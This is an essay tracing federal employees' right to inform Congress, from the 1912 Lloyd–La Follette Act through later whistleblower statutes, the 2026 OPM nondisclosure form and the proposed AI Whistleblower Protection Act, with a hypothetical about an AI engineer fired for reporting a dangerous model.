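# The Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912 as a Precedent for AI Whistleblowers' Disclosures to Congress

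## The gag orders and the law that ended them, 1895–1912

The Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912 guarantees US federal employees the right to petition Congress and to give it information. It comes up in debates about AI workers because of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect employees of private AI companies who take warnings to lawmakers, and federal protection for that kind of disclosure began with the 1912 Act. Grassley also put out a news release on the older law's history in July 2018.

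The Act is named after James Lloyd, a Democratic congressman from Missouri, and Robert La Follette, a Republican senator from Wisconsin. Congress passed it as section 6 of a Post Office budget law, *An Act Making appropriations for the service of the Post Office Department* (1912). It was part of a postal law because postal workers, especially the clerks who sorted mail on moving trains, had fought hardest for it. Sarah Milov, a historian at the University of Virginia, reconstructed their campaign from hearings, postal records and union papers in *Gags and Grievance* (2024), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

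### The orders

By the 1890s, postal workers had learned that lobbying worked. The Pendleton Act of 1883 had introduced competitive examinations for federal jobs and barred dismissals on openly political grounds. Letter carriers could now expect to keep their jobs when the president changed, so they had a reason to try to improve them. In 1884 they persuaded Congress to give them 15 days of paid leave, according to *How a fight with President Teddy Roosevelt stripped letter carriers of their right to strike* (2023), an article in their union's magazine, The Postal Record. In 1888 Congress gave them an eight-hour day over the Post Office's objections. The Post Office read the law as allowing a 56-hour week, but a carrier from Salt Lake City sued and won in the Supreme Court.

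Postmaster General William Wilson tried to stop the lobbying in 1895. He forbade all postal employees, from postmasters to railway clerks, to visit Washington to influence legislation, even on unpaid leave. Anyone who disobeyed could be removed. Wilson argued that the government paid postal workers to do their assigned duties, that securing legislation was a job for elected representatives, and that he would himself supply whatever information Congress wanted about a postal bill. The National Association of Letter Carriers recalls in *The Reign of Terror* that the Department enforced the order poorly and that workers widely ignored it. Milov agrees that it was hard to enforce, but finds that it gave superintendents a pretext for removing clerks, often because they were organizing.

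President Theodore Roosevelt extended the restrictions beyond the Post Office after postal workers flooded him with telegrams and petitions and conservative leaders in Congress complained to him about the lobbying. Executive Order 163, issued on 31 January 1902, covered everyone serving in or under the executive departments, in Washington or outside it. It forbade them to ask for more pay, or to try to influence any other legislation "in their own interest", alone or through an association, except through the head of their department. The penalty was dismissal. The order clearly covered a clerk who asked Congress for a safer mail car, but the phrase "in their own interest" left a gap, at least on paper, because an employee who reported a fraud with nothing to gain from it was not lobbying for himself.

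The order did not apply to the carriers' families. In September 1905, 72 women from 52 cities met in Portland, Oregon, formed a national auxiliary to the letter carriers' union, and took over some of the lobbying that the men could no longer do openly.

Roosevelt also made it easier to fire people, which gave the ban much of its force. Earlier rules had required a supervisor to give reasons in writing so that the employee could answer them. A separate order of 1902 let supervisors remove an employee for almost any cause if they believed that removal would promote the efficiency of the service. Roosevelt's *Executive Order* of 17 October 1905 let a department head remove an employee without a hearing if he judged the employee inefficient or incapable. The head still had to write down the cause and file it, but he did not have to show it to the employee. (The letter carriers' union dates this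 change to 1906 and incorrectly describes it as ending written reasons.) On 25 January 1906, Executive Order 402 revised the gag order, extending the ban and its penalty to federal employees whom the 1902 version had missed.

That August the Post Office restricted what its railway clerks could say publicly. A new departmental order required "respectful relations" with the railroad companies that carried the mail. Clerks faced discipline and possible removal if they criticized railroad officials over the mail service, either by giving information to newspapers or by discussing the officials' acts and omissions in public. A clerk with a safety complaint could take it to his superior officer. A clerk in Texas did so after a colleague died in a car known to be unsafe. He was told that the Department did not control how cars were built, and that men unwilling to take the risks had no place in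 the service.

Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, issued the last and broadest of the orders, *Executive Order 1142* (1909), on 26 November. It covered bureau and division chiefs and all their subordinates in every department, as well as Army, Navy and Marine Corps officers stationed in Washington. They could not ask Congress, a committee or a single member for legislation, money or "congressional action of any kind" without the department head's knowledge and consent. Nor could they answer a request for information from Congress except through the head or with his authorization. A mail clerk who, without that authorization, answered a congressman's question about the state of his mail car would break the order. Taft's order named no penalty, but Roosevelt's, which threatened dismissal, also stayed in force until 1912. Taft's Postmaster General, Frank Hitchcock, meanwhile barred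 postal employees from any public comment on railway accidents, in an order that clerks called the "wreck gag".

Taft had a reasonable case for at least part of this. His administration argued that it was more efficient for each department to deal with Congress through its head, and a president trying to control spending has good reason to stop bureau chiefs from asking Congress for money without his knowledge. Congress also still had a formal way to get information. Taft's *Executive Order 1062* (1909), issued seven months before the gag order, directed department heads to comply whenever either House passed a resolution asking for information, or to refer the matter to the president if they thought an answer would harm the public interest. Taft also defended the restrictions on principle, telling a railroad workers' union in May 1911 that government employees were a "privileged class" whose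 work the government could not do without, and that it could fairly impose conditions on them that would be wrong for workers in private firms.

Every permitted route to Congress went through the official who might have something to hide. A resolution requesting information helps only when members already know enough to ask the right question.

### What the railway mail clerks could not tell Congress

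The Post Office leased its mail cars from the railroads. Most were old wooden cars, usually converted from baggage cars, and they ran directly behind the engine, although the railroads had upgraded other cars to steel. Collisions crushed them, and the clerks' oil lamps then set fire to the wreckage. Between 1887 and 1892 the service counted 41 deaths and 1,610 injuries. In 1909 alone, a record 27 clerks died, 98 were seriously injured and 617 were slightly injured. That was roughly one casualty for every twenty of the service's about 15,000 clerks.

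The public also had a stake in this, because passengers rode on the same trains and the government paid the railroads for the use of these cars. Frank Morrison, secretary of the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the country's main union federation, suggested to Congress that the government might be paying too much, and the clerks were best placed to report it if so.

One of the clerks, 28-year-old Urban Walter, started a magazine in 1909 to say it anyway. He called it the *Harpoon*, described it on the masthead as "a magazine that hurts", and sent Hitchcock an advance copy of the first issue. The Department replied that it had accepted his resignation, though he had not offered it. Another clerk found a dead rat in the drinking water of his mail car and sent it to Walter. Walter printed a photograph of it, and the Department fired the clerk. It also removed the editor of a smaller paper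 in Seattle after an inspector objected that the editor had urged readers to subscribe to the *Harpoon*.

The Department seems not to have foreseen that dismissing Walter would free him to write full time. By 1911, by his own count, more than 10,000 clerks subscribed. Early that year, while the House was considering a law to replace wooden mail cars with steel ones, he mailed a special bulletin against the gag orders. Postal inspectors in Denver intercepted the envelopes, and Walter was arrested and told to remove the offending passages. He complied, using a black ribbon and a notice that read "Censored Matter Inside", and then printed a record 200,000 copies of the next regular issue.

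The case of Charles Quackenbush, a Boston clerk with 12 years in the service, drew the most attention in Congress. In the spring of 1911 he ran for president of the New England division of the Railway Mail Association, an employees' organization that the Department dominated. He promised to oppose the gag rules and proposed making the *Harpoon* the association's official paper. His opponent, the sitting president, reported to a postal inspector that Quackenbush had met AFL organizers. On 3 April the Department dismissed Quackenbush for "disloyalty" and a "disposition to create strife". His superintendent could not explain the dismissal, because the service had recently rated Quackenbush at 93 or better on every measure, from case examinations to attendance. The inspector did find that he had been in a fistfight in 1908, but nobody had brought charges over it until he ran for office. Quackenbush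 still won the election, by 563 votes to 328.

Two senators and a congressman from New England asked for an explanation, and in May 1912 the Senate published the 265-page file. It showed that the inspectors had used informants and searched for a reason to justify the removal. Taft had already relented on 22 April, ordering that Quackenbush could return to work on the ground that the offense deserved no more than a year's suspension without pay, which he had already served. Quackenbush is an imperfect example of a man punished for informing Congress, since the Department pursued him for organizing. But he was organizing against the gag orders, and the officials who removed him did not clearly distinguish organizing from informing Congress.

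### The bill in Congress

The AFL had been complaining about the orders since Roosevelt's presidency, and it drafted the bill that became the 1912 Act. Its president, Samuel Gompers, persuaded the House Committee on Reform in the Civil Service to hold hearings, and testified on 20 April 1911. He pointed out that a convicted murderer could still petition the government but a mail clerk could not. He also argued that the orders restricted Congress itself, because forbidding employees to answer its questions had the same effect as forbidding it to ask them.

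Joseph Stewart, the Second Assistant Postmaster General, defended the Department before the committee. He accepted that the right of petition was inherent in American government and that a man kept it when he took a government job. He said the only restriction was that the petition had to go to the head of the department, who would transmit it. One congressman asked whether a right was still complete if another man stood in the way. Another asked what the employee could do if his superior suppressed the petition. Stewart offered no remedy and argued instead that anyone who enters government service accepts a duty to which his ordinary rights are subordinate. That position is coherent and close to Taft's, but by taking it Stewart gave up the claim that the orders affected only the route a petition took.

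Carl Van Dyke then described what happened to complaints made through official channels. He was a former clerk who had resigned after the Department demoted him in early 1911 for stirring up discontent. He told the committee that he would not have dared to appear if he had wanted his job back. Van Dyke read out letters from clerks about their mail cars, along with the St. Paul superintendent's reply to a clerk who had reported his car's condition through the proper channels. The superintendent accused the clerk of exaggerating and added, "A Mail car is a workshop, not a drawing room or a parlor." He had got his information about both the car and the clerk from an employee of the Great Northern Railway, which leased the car to the government. The Department fired the clerk. Van Dyke thought public employees should instead have a duty to report such dangers.

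His evidence came from people with a grievance, and he had one himself. But Stewart spent two days before the committee without discrediting that evidence. The members decided to write a law to prevent postal clerks from losing their jobs for appealing to Congress.

To collect evidence of his own, La Follette sent the railway mail clerks a questionnaire asking how the gag orders affected them and whether anyone had pressed them to leave a union. He almost certainly did so in 1911. Milov has the questionnaire appearing on the same day as an order that Taft issued on 8 April 1912, but her notes cite stories in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* of 8 April 1911. She also puts it a few days after Quackenbush's dismissal and before the House hearings, both of which belong to April 1911. A wire story of 13 August 1912, *La Follette Charges Postal Department With Espionage* (in Utah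 Digital Newspapers), confirms that he sent about 15,000 letters but gives no date for them.

The replies convinced La Follette that conditions in the railway mail were probably more arbitrary than anywhere else in the civil service. He told the Senate that clerks had been dismissed merely for meeting union organizers. He also reported that the Department had removed a Chicago clerk who publicized the unsanitary rooms where he and his colleagues worked; four Chicago clerks had died of tuberculosis. La Follette held up a bundle of replies that someone had opened before they reached him. His figures should be read with some caution because they rest on the clerks who chose to write back, and because he was running against Taft for the Republican nomination in 1912.

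Taft had begun to retreat before the bill passed. In December 1911 he restored the rule that an employee facing removal must receive a statement of reasons and have time to answer it in writing. On 8 April 1912, Executive Order 1514 replaced the gag orders of 1906 and 1909. It allowed employees to address petitions and other communications on public business to Congress, and required department heads to forward them "without delay", with any comment they thought the public interest required. The forwarding requirement addressed the question Stewart could not answer, about superiors who suppress petitions, but it didn't help a clerk who feared his superior's reaction, because the superior still read every complaint first and knew who had written it.

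Congress wanted more than that. Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, collected the members' objections in his testimony on *The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2009*. Lloyd warned the House that department heads could "withhold information and suppress the truth". In the Senate, James Reed of Missouri objected to letting the executive deny Congress sources of information that should be open to it.

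The bill had serious opponents in the Senate. The committee in charge of it at first recommended removing the clause on informing Congress. It held that employees could petition directly as citizens, but that grievances about the job belonged in administrative channels. Senator Jonathan Bourne argued that letting a worker go over his superior's head would destroy discipline. Other senators feared that a union tied to the AFL might draw postal workers into a strike against the government. Gompers helped Reed draft an amendment to address that fear. The AFL gave up little by doing so, because it had no power to order its member unions to strike. After a long floor debate, the committee proposed a compromise that kept the clause on Congress, and Taft signed the whole postal budget into law on 24 August 1912.

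### What the Act provided

Two of the four changes in Section 6 concerned dismissal. The section barred the removal of anyone in the classified civil service, meaning the jobs under the merit system, except for a cause that would promote the efficiency of the service. It also entitled the employee to notice, a copy of the written charges and a reasonable time to answer them in writing, but not to witnesses or a hearing unless the removing officer chose to allow them. Taft had already conceded much of this by executive order, but a president could revoke an order at will. The rules on dismissal had changed in 1902, 1905 and 1911, and changing them again would now require an act of Congress.

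The third provision barred removing, demoting or cutting the pay of postal employees for belonging to a union or presenting a grievance to Congress. The protection for union members applied only if the union had no tie to an outside organization that imposed a duty to strike against the United States or offered to help with such a strike.

The fourth provision, which survives as 5 U.S.C. § 7211, was the broadest. It covered civil service employees in general, acting alone or together. Their right to petition Congress or any of its members, and to furnish information to either House, a committee or a member, "shall not be denied or interfered with". An employee could now write to Congress directly, without his department head's consent. But section 6 set no penalty for an official who interfered, and it named no court or agency to which the employee could complain.

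## Later law: remedies and nondisclosure agreements

The right to inform Congress, which "may not be interfered with or denied", survives almost word for word in section 7211 of title 5 of the US Code. The section still provides no remedy. An employee demoted for writing to a senator could cite it, but she would need another legal basis for getting her job back.

For decades, federal employees' remedies came from the civil service rules on dismissal and demotion. The 1912 Act required written charges, and later statutes and executive orders added appeals, eventually to the Civil Service Commission, which then ran the merit system. An appeal could restore a job and lost pay, but it could not compensate anyone for distress or a damaged reputation, and it carried no penalty for the offending official. In *Bush v. Lucas* (1983), the Supreme Court considered whether an employee could sue his boss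 for the harms an appeal did not cover.

### Bush v. Lucas

William Bush was an aerospace engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The center reassigned him twice in 1974, and in 1975 he told reporters, sometimes on television, that his job was worthless and that the center was wasting taxpayers' money. Its director, William Lucas, demoted him for making misleading and often false statements. The demotion cut his pay by more than $9,000 a year. Bush lost his first appeal, but a review board later found that the demotion violated the First Amendment, and he got his old position back with about $30,000 in back pay. He had meanwhile sued Lucas personally for damages.

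Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a unanimous Court, assumed that Lucas had violated Bush's rights and that back pay had not made up for all the harm, but still refused to allow the suit. The Court had sometimes let people sue federal officials directly under the Constitution, but Congress had built an elaborate system of remedies for federal employees "step by step", weighing job security and free speech against discipline. Stevens thought Congress was better placed to decide whether supervisors should also be personally liable for damages. He added that a supervisor who feared a lawsuit might hesitate to discipline someone who deserved it.

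The 1912 Act was one of those steps. Stevens recounted the history of the gag orders and noted that several legislators had cited them as their reason for passing the Act. This history did not help Bush, because it showed that Congress had long known that outspoken employees were punished and had chosen its own ways of dealing with it. Bush had gone to the press, but the reasoning also applies to employees who go to Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation at work has the remedies that Congress wrote, and the courts will not add a damages suit against the supervisor.

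### The remedies Congress wrote

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 came too late for Bush, but it created most of the system employees use now. It replaced the Civil Service Commission with several bodies, including the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears employees' appeals, and a Special Counsel, who investigates complaints and can bring cases to the Board. It also prohibited retaliation for a disclosure that an employee reasonably believed showed lawbreaking, mismanagement, abuse of authority, gross waste of public money, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That last category protects a warning about a serious, identifiable danger even if nobody has broken a law.

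The 1978 law worked badly. In *Whistleblower Protections*, a Senate speech, Grassley (2014) recalled that the share of employees who kept quiet about wrongdoing for fear of retaliation nearly doubled in the early 1980s. One weakness was that employees punished with something less than removal or demotion, such as a transfer, generally depended on the Special Counsel to take up their cases. Grassley and Senator Carl Levin introduced a stronger bill in February 1987. It passed both houses without opposition the following year, but President Reagan pocket-vetoed it, leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourned. The senators tried again, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Whistleblower Protection Act on 10 April 1989.

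The 1989 Act let employees take their own cases to the Board after first going to the Special Counsel. It also eased their burden of proof. An employee now has to show only that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation, and can often do so by showing that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. The agency then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This burden matters in practice because almost anyone's personnel file contains something a determined superior can use. In 1911, inspectors searching for a reason to dismiss Charles Quackenbush found an old fistfight.

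The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that heard nearly all of these cases, then narrowed the law. It denied protection to employees who had reported wrongdoing to the wrongdoer, repeated something already known, or made the report as part of their ordinary duties. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 overrode those rulings and allowed compensatory damages, which cover harms beyond lost pay.

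Suppose a food inspector tells a senator's staff that her agency is falsifying safety records, and the agency transfers her to another state. She complains to the Office of Special Counsel. If that office closes her case or does not agree within 120 days to seek a remedy for her, she can go to the Board, which can reverse the transfer and award back pay, damages and legal costs. If she loses there, she can appeal to a federal circuit court. Government Executive's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (2026) describes much the same route, which can also begin with an agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. An employee who is fired can usually appeal straight to the Board. The process can be very slow. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Board had too few members to decide appeals.

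These protections partly overlap with § 7211, which covers any information an employee gives Congress. The whistleblower statutes protect her only if she reasonably believes the information shows one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger.

They also leave out the main intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). President Obama gave employees of those agencies limited protection by directive in October 2012. A July 2014 statute put protections into law, including for disclosures to the congressional intelligence committees, but left enforcement to the president.

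The FBI has a separate system, and its early history shows that a right can have little effect when the agency concerned has to write the procedure. The 1989 Act told the Attorney General to issue rules for FBI whistleblowers. Grassley complained that the Justice Department ignored the instruction for nearly ten years. In the meantime Fred Whitehurst, an FBI forensic explosives expert, wrote close to 250 letters to the department's inspector general about problems in the FBI crime laboratory. The rules appeared in 1997, after the FBI had suspended him, and in February 1998 the Bureau settled with him for more than $1 million. Congress did not let FBI employees appeal to the Board until the end of 2022.

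The whistleblower statutes protect an employee who takes classified evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or the Special Counsel, but not one who gives classified information to the press. Since 2019 the law has also protected giving such evidence to Congress, provided that the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and that it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods.

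### Cutting off an official's pay

Neither § 7211 nor the whistleblower statutes fully protected Richard Foster, the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. In 2003 Congress was debating a prescription drug benefit that the Congressional Budget Office expected to cost $395 billion over ten years. Foster's estimates were well above $500 billion, and some conservative members had said they would not vote for anything over $400 billion. When congressional staff asked for his figures, the agency's administrator, Thomas Scully, ordered him to withhold them and threatened to fire him if he didn't. The bill passed narrowly that November, and the administration published an estimate of $534 billion early the next year.

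It is doubtful that the 1989 Act would have protected Foster if he had sent Congress his cost estimate, because an actuary's estimate is not evidence of a crime or of mismanagement. Section 7211 plainly covered such a disclosure but provided no remedy. Since the late 1990s, Congress had also included a provision in spending laws that barred the use of federal money to pay the salary of any official who prevented another employee from communicating with Congress about the agency's work, or threatened to punish the employee for it.

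The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applied that provision in September 2004. It concluded that the Department of Health and Human Services had no money it could lawfully use to pay Scully while he was silencing Foster, and that the department should seek to recover the salary. Scully had already left for the private sector. The Justice Department had advised in May 2004 that Scully could lawfully tell Foster what to withhold, because the Constitution gives the president control over information within the executive branch. Health and Human Services rejected GAO's conclusion, and GAO cannot force an agency to recover an illegal payment.

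In a later case, officials at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had stopped one of its regional directors from communicating with Congress. Grassley's office referred the matter to GAO, which found in 2016 that part of the officials' pay had been unlawful. HUD began trying to recover the money in 2017, as Grassley (2026) recounts in a letter to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy. The threat to an official's own salary is a deterrent that Bush could not obtain in 1983. But it works only if an agency is willing to pursue its own officials, and the employee they silenced gets nothing from it.

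### Silence by signature

An official who orders an employee not to talk to Congress leaves evidence of interference. A nondisclosure agreement is less conspicuous, because the employee signs it in advance, often with other forms, and may keep quiet for years without anyone threatening her.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration asked employees with access to classified information to sign a standard nondisclosure form that covered "classifiable" as well as classified material. Grassley objected that the term included anything the government might classify later. Employees had no way to know whether an unmarked document would later be classified.

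In the spring of 1987 the Defense Department asked Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst, to sign the form, and he refused. Fitzgerald had told Congress in 1968 that the C-5 transport plane was heading for a cost overrun of about $2 billion. The Air Force got rid of him, and the White House tapes later revealed President Nixon telling an aide to do so. Grassley says Fitzgerald was reinstated 12 years later, but the Civil Service Commission ruled for him in 1973 and he did not get his old post back until 1982, after more litigation. He also sued Nixon for damages, but the Supreme Court held the same year that a president cannot be sued for his official acts.

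Grassley said the form "arguably violated" the 1912 Act because it required employees to get written authorization before giving "classifiable" information to anyone, including Congress. Taft's 1909 gag order had also required a superior's consent before an employee could answer Congress, but the new form made the restriction a promise by the employee. In December 1987 Congress passed Grassley's anti-gag provision as a rider to a spending law. The rider barred the use of money to enforce any nondisclosure agreement that interfered with the right to inform Congress.

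In 1988 a federal district judge in Washington struck down the rider, holding that Congress had intruded on the president's power to protect national security information. The American Foreign Service Association, which represents US diplomats and had sued over the forms, appealed directly to the Supreme Court. By the time the Court ruled, in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (April 1989), the government had replaced the form with one that dropped the word "classifiable". In an unsigned opinion, the justices set the judge's ruling aside and sent the case back, telling him not to decide the relative powers of Congress and the president unless he had to.

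That was a sensible way to dispose of a dispute that was already shrinking, but it left open how far a president can control what employees tell Congress. The Justice Department answered that question in the president's favor when it advised on Foster's case 15 years later. The rider survived. Grassley said in a 2014 speech that every spending bill until 2013 had included it, but his 2026 letter cites a 2024 spending law that still contained it.

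The 2012 Act made the anti-gag provision permanent. Agencies may not implement or enforce any nondisclosure policy, form or agreement unless it includes a set statement that it does not alter employees' existing rights and duties. The statement expressly covers communications to Congress, reports of wrongdoing to an inspector general or the Special Counsel, and any other whistleblower protection. This is useful because an employee who has just signed a promise of secrecy is unlikely to look up § 7211.

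Many agencies have neglected this requirement. When Grassley checked 15 departments in 2014, only the Treasury could document full compliance. Eight documented partial compliance, two could not document any, and four, including the Justice Department, did not reply. *Watchdog* (Wagner, 2026), an August 2026 article in the trade publication Government Executive, reported that the NSA's own inspector general had found the agency's agreements out of line with whistleblower law.

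### The 2026 draft form

On 26 May 2026, OPM released a draft nondisclosure agreement that any federal agency could require its staff to sign. OPM's notice, *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register the next day. The draft covered "non-public, confidential, or proprietary" information that the law required employees to keep private, including information about personnel matters, procurement, pending decisions and internal agency operations. Information about internal operations would have included a railway clerk's account of the state of his mail car.

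OPM had a serious argument for the form. Federal employees already have legal duties to protect private records and unfinished government business, and OPM maintained that the form would only document those duties while preserving whistleblower rights. Its director, Scott Kupor, pointed out in OPM's announcement that private companies routinely ask for such agreements. The notice also listed leaks that OPM considered dangerous, including the names and contact details of about 4,500 immigration enforcement employees. A weaker example was OPM's claim that employees had told newspapers about the US raid on Venezuela before it happened. Walker (2026), in *Trump Admin Retreats From Plan to Require Federal Workers to Sign NDAs*, reports that the newspapers denied receiving leaks before the operation.

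Grassley, by then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, agreed in his letter of 8 June that leaks which endanger lives are unacceptable, but he had specific objections to the draft. It preserved disclosures to Congress and inspectors general but left out the Office of Special Counsel, which the statute requires such forms to mention. It also put the whistleblower language in its third section, and he wanted it at the end, next to the signature, so that employees would know they were not signing those rights away.

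A footnote to OPM's notice creates a further problem. It describes permitted disclosures to Congress using the whistleblower statutes' list of violations, waste, abuse and danger, and does not mention § 7211. OPM offered the list as an example and perhaps did not mean it to be complete. But an employee in Foster's position, with an inconvenient estimate and no wrongdoing to report, could easily conclude that she had to stay silent.

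Others wanted OPM to drop the form. In a joint comment, Protect Democracy (2026) and other organizations argued that it would violate the First Amendment, especially when combined with OPM's new rules on "suitability", meaning a person's fitness for federal employment. Those rules, which OPM finalized in July, made refusing to sign a nondisclosure agreement, or violating one, a possible ground for removal (Government Executive, 2026). On 2 September, appeals against suitability decisions moved from the Board to OPM, according to OPM's guidance to agencies. OPM, which drafted the form, would therefore also hear the appeal of an employee removed on suitability grounds for refusing to sign it.

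Members of Congress responded with two bills that revive older ideas. In August, Representatives Eugene Vindman and Suhas Subramanyam introduced one that would let employees sue their agency in federal district court if it punished them under a nondisclosure agreement for a protected disclosure. Government Executive called this the bill's biggest departure from existing policy. *Bush v. Lucas* had left Congress to decide whether employees needed another remedy, and the bill would provide one, though against the agency rather than the boss. In November, according to *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge* (Wagner, 2026), Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Greg Landsman proposed to deny OPM the money to finalize or implement its form. Grassley had used the same power over spending in 1987.

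In early December 2026, after about 30,000 public comments, most of them hostile, OPM published a narrower proposal, which it described as "restyled as a certification rather than an agreement". Walker reports that it would cover only material that employees know to be protected from release by a law, a presidential order, an agency rule or another enforceable policy, and that OPM disclaims any new restriction on protected disclosures. This improves on the earlier form, which covered "non-public" information in general, but it is still only a proposal. The new name may not change much for an employee who refuses to sign, because the executive order of February 2025 that led to the suitability rules had told OPM to address refusal to "certify compliance" with nondisclosure obligations.

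## How the AI bill would protect disclosures to Congress

Like the federal government, OpenAI has asked employees to promise silence in writing. Until the spring of 2024, it pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, even on the basis of public facts, or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). The agreements became a national controversy that May, and OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025).

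A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

OpenAI whistleblowers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Grassley's office obtained the letter. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarizes their allegations that the company's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's approval before disclosures to federal authorities, and made workers give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons gave such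 agreements as their reason for the AI bill. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says they discourage disclosures to the federal government, "including Congress".

### What protects a private AI worker now

Section 7211 covers only federal employees, so it does not protect an OpenAI engineer. Congress has protected private workers one industry or subject at a time, as it did for nuclear workers in 1978 and airline workers in 2000. Two of the laws protecting private workers could apply to an AI worker who gives information to Congress.

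The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud, and some related frauds, to a member or committee of Congress. Congress extended the act to those companies' subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covers employees of their private contractors. It still does not cover most employees of a privately held AI company. Its focus on fraud is also a limitation, because a dangerous model is not a fraud unless the company has misled someone about it.

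The law for federal contractors' staff, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, comes closer. It protects disclosures to Congress about waste and lawbreaking connected with a federal contract or grant, and about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. (Defense contractors' staff have a similar law.) An engineer at an AI company with government contracts may therefore already have some protection, which Sayidali and colleagues overlook when they say private-sector law generally doesn't cover AI safety warnings. But the law doesn't cover staff whose employer has no federal contract or grant, or contractors' work for the intelligence agencies. A company could also argue that the danger must relate to the contract.

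State law fills only part of the gap. California's general whistleblower statute covers only violations of law. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some warnings about danger, but only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed the group of workers SB 53 protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

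### What the bill provides

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, so it applies well beyond AI developers. For example, a hospital could violate it by firing a nurse for telling her senator about a dangerous AI diagnostic system.

The bill would protect disclosures of two kinds of information. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Weak protection of the files that make up a leading model would qualify. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second half matters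 most for AI safety because it applies even when no one has broken a law.

The bill would protect a worker who reasonably believes that what she reports is a vulnerability or violation, even if she is wrong. She could report it to any member or committee of Congress, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or the Attorney General without telling her employer first. The bill would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to someone else at the company with the authority to deal with the problem, and workers who testify in or assist a congressional investigation.

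### One engineer's case

Suppose an engineer at a privately held AI company with no federal contracts tests a new model and finds that, with a little prompting, it will plan cyberattacks that could shut down a regional power grid. (Bullock and Arnold use a similar example.) The company adds a safeguard that her team can get around in minutes, and releases the model anyway. No law clearly forbids the release. She sends her test results to a Senate committee, and two weeks later the company fires her.

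Today she would probably have no federal claim, because she has reported no fraud and her employer has no federal contract. SB 53 might help her if she works in California, the law covers her job, and the danger is large enough.

Under the AI bill, she is an employee and a Senate committee is a protected recipient. Her difficulty is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because the company would argue that it responded by adding a safeguard. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call the phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that it makes a whistleblower prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. That overstates her burden, because she needs only a reasonable belief on both points, and a safeguard that fails in minutes is good evidence that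 the response was inadequate. But they are right that the phrase gives employers an extra defense. It would do the most harm to an engineer who wrote to the committee on the day she found the danger, before the company had had time to respond.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act", and her test results may be trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to government officials in confidence, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She suspects no violation, so the company could argue that sending the results was unlawful and therefore unprotected. It might well lose, since that reading would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but a sentence in the bill could settle the question in advance.

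She would next complain to the Labor Department. The bill uses the complaint procedure from the law that protects airline workers, 49 U.S.C. § 42121(b), which gives a worker 90 days to file. This deadline is easy to miss because the bill itself includes much longer periods: six years from the retaliation, or three years from when the worker learned the relevant facts, with a limit of ten. Those periods apply to lawsuits, which she can't bring without first filing a complaint. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the time limit as at least three years and leaves out this first step. Unless Congress clarifies the text, an engineer who waited six months to complain could lose her case because she missed the 90-day deadline.

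She would have the same burden of proof that federal employees have had since 1989, and her dismissal only two weeks after her letter would help her meet it. If the Labor Department's investigators find reasonable cause to believe her, the airline procedure lets the department order the company to take her back while the case continues. Getting a court to enforce that order could be harder. In 2006, a federal appeals court refused to enforce such an order under Sarbanes–Oxley.

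If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal district court and ask for a jury. An arbitration clause in her contract would not stop her, because no agreement could waive her rights under the bill or make her arbitrate first. A federal employee who complains to the Merit Systems Protection Board gets no jury, so the AI engineer would be better off on this point.

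If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation for her other losses, including legal costs. The value of double back pay depends on whether it includes equity, which the bill does not mention. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If she earned that much and spent a year out of work, double back pay would be about $1.1 million with equity and about $557,000 without it. Courts disagree about how to treat unvested equity, and she would not know which figure applied until late in the case.

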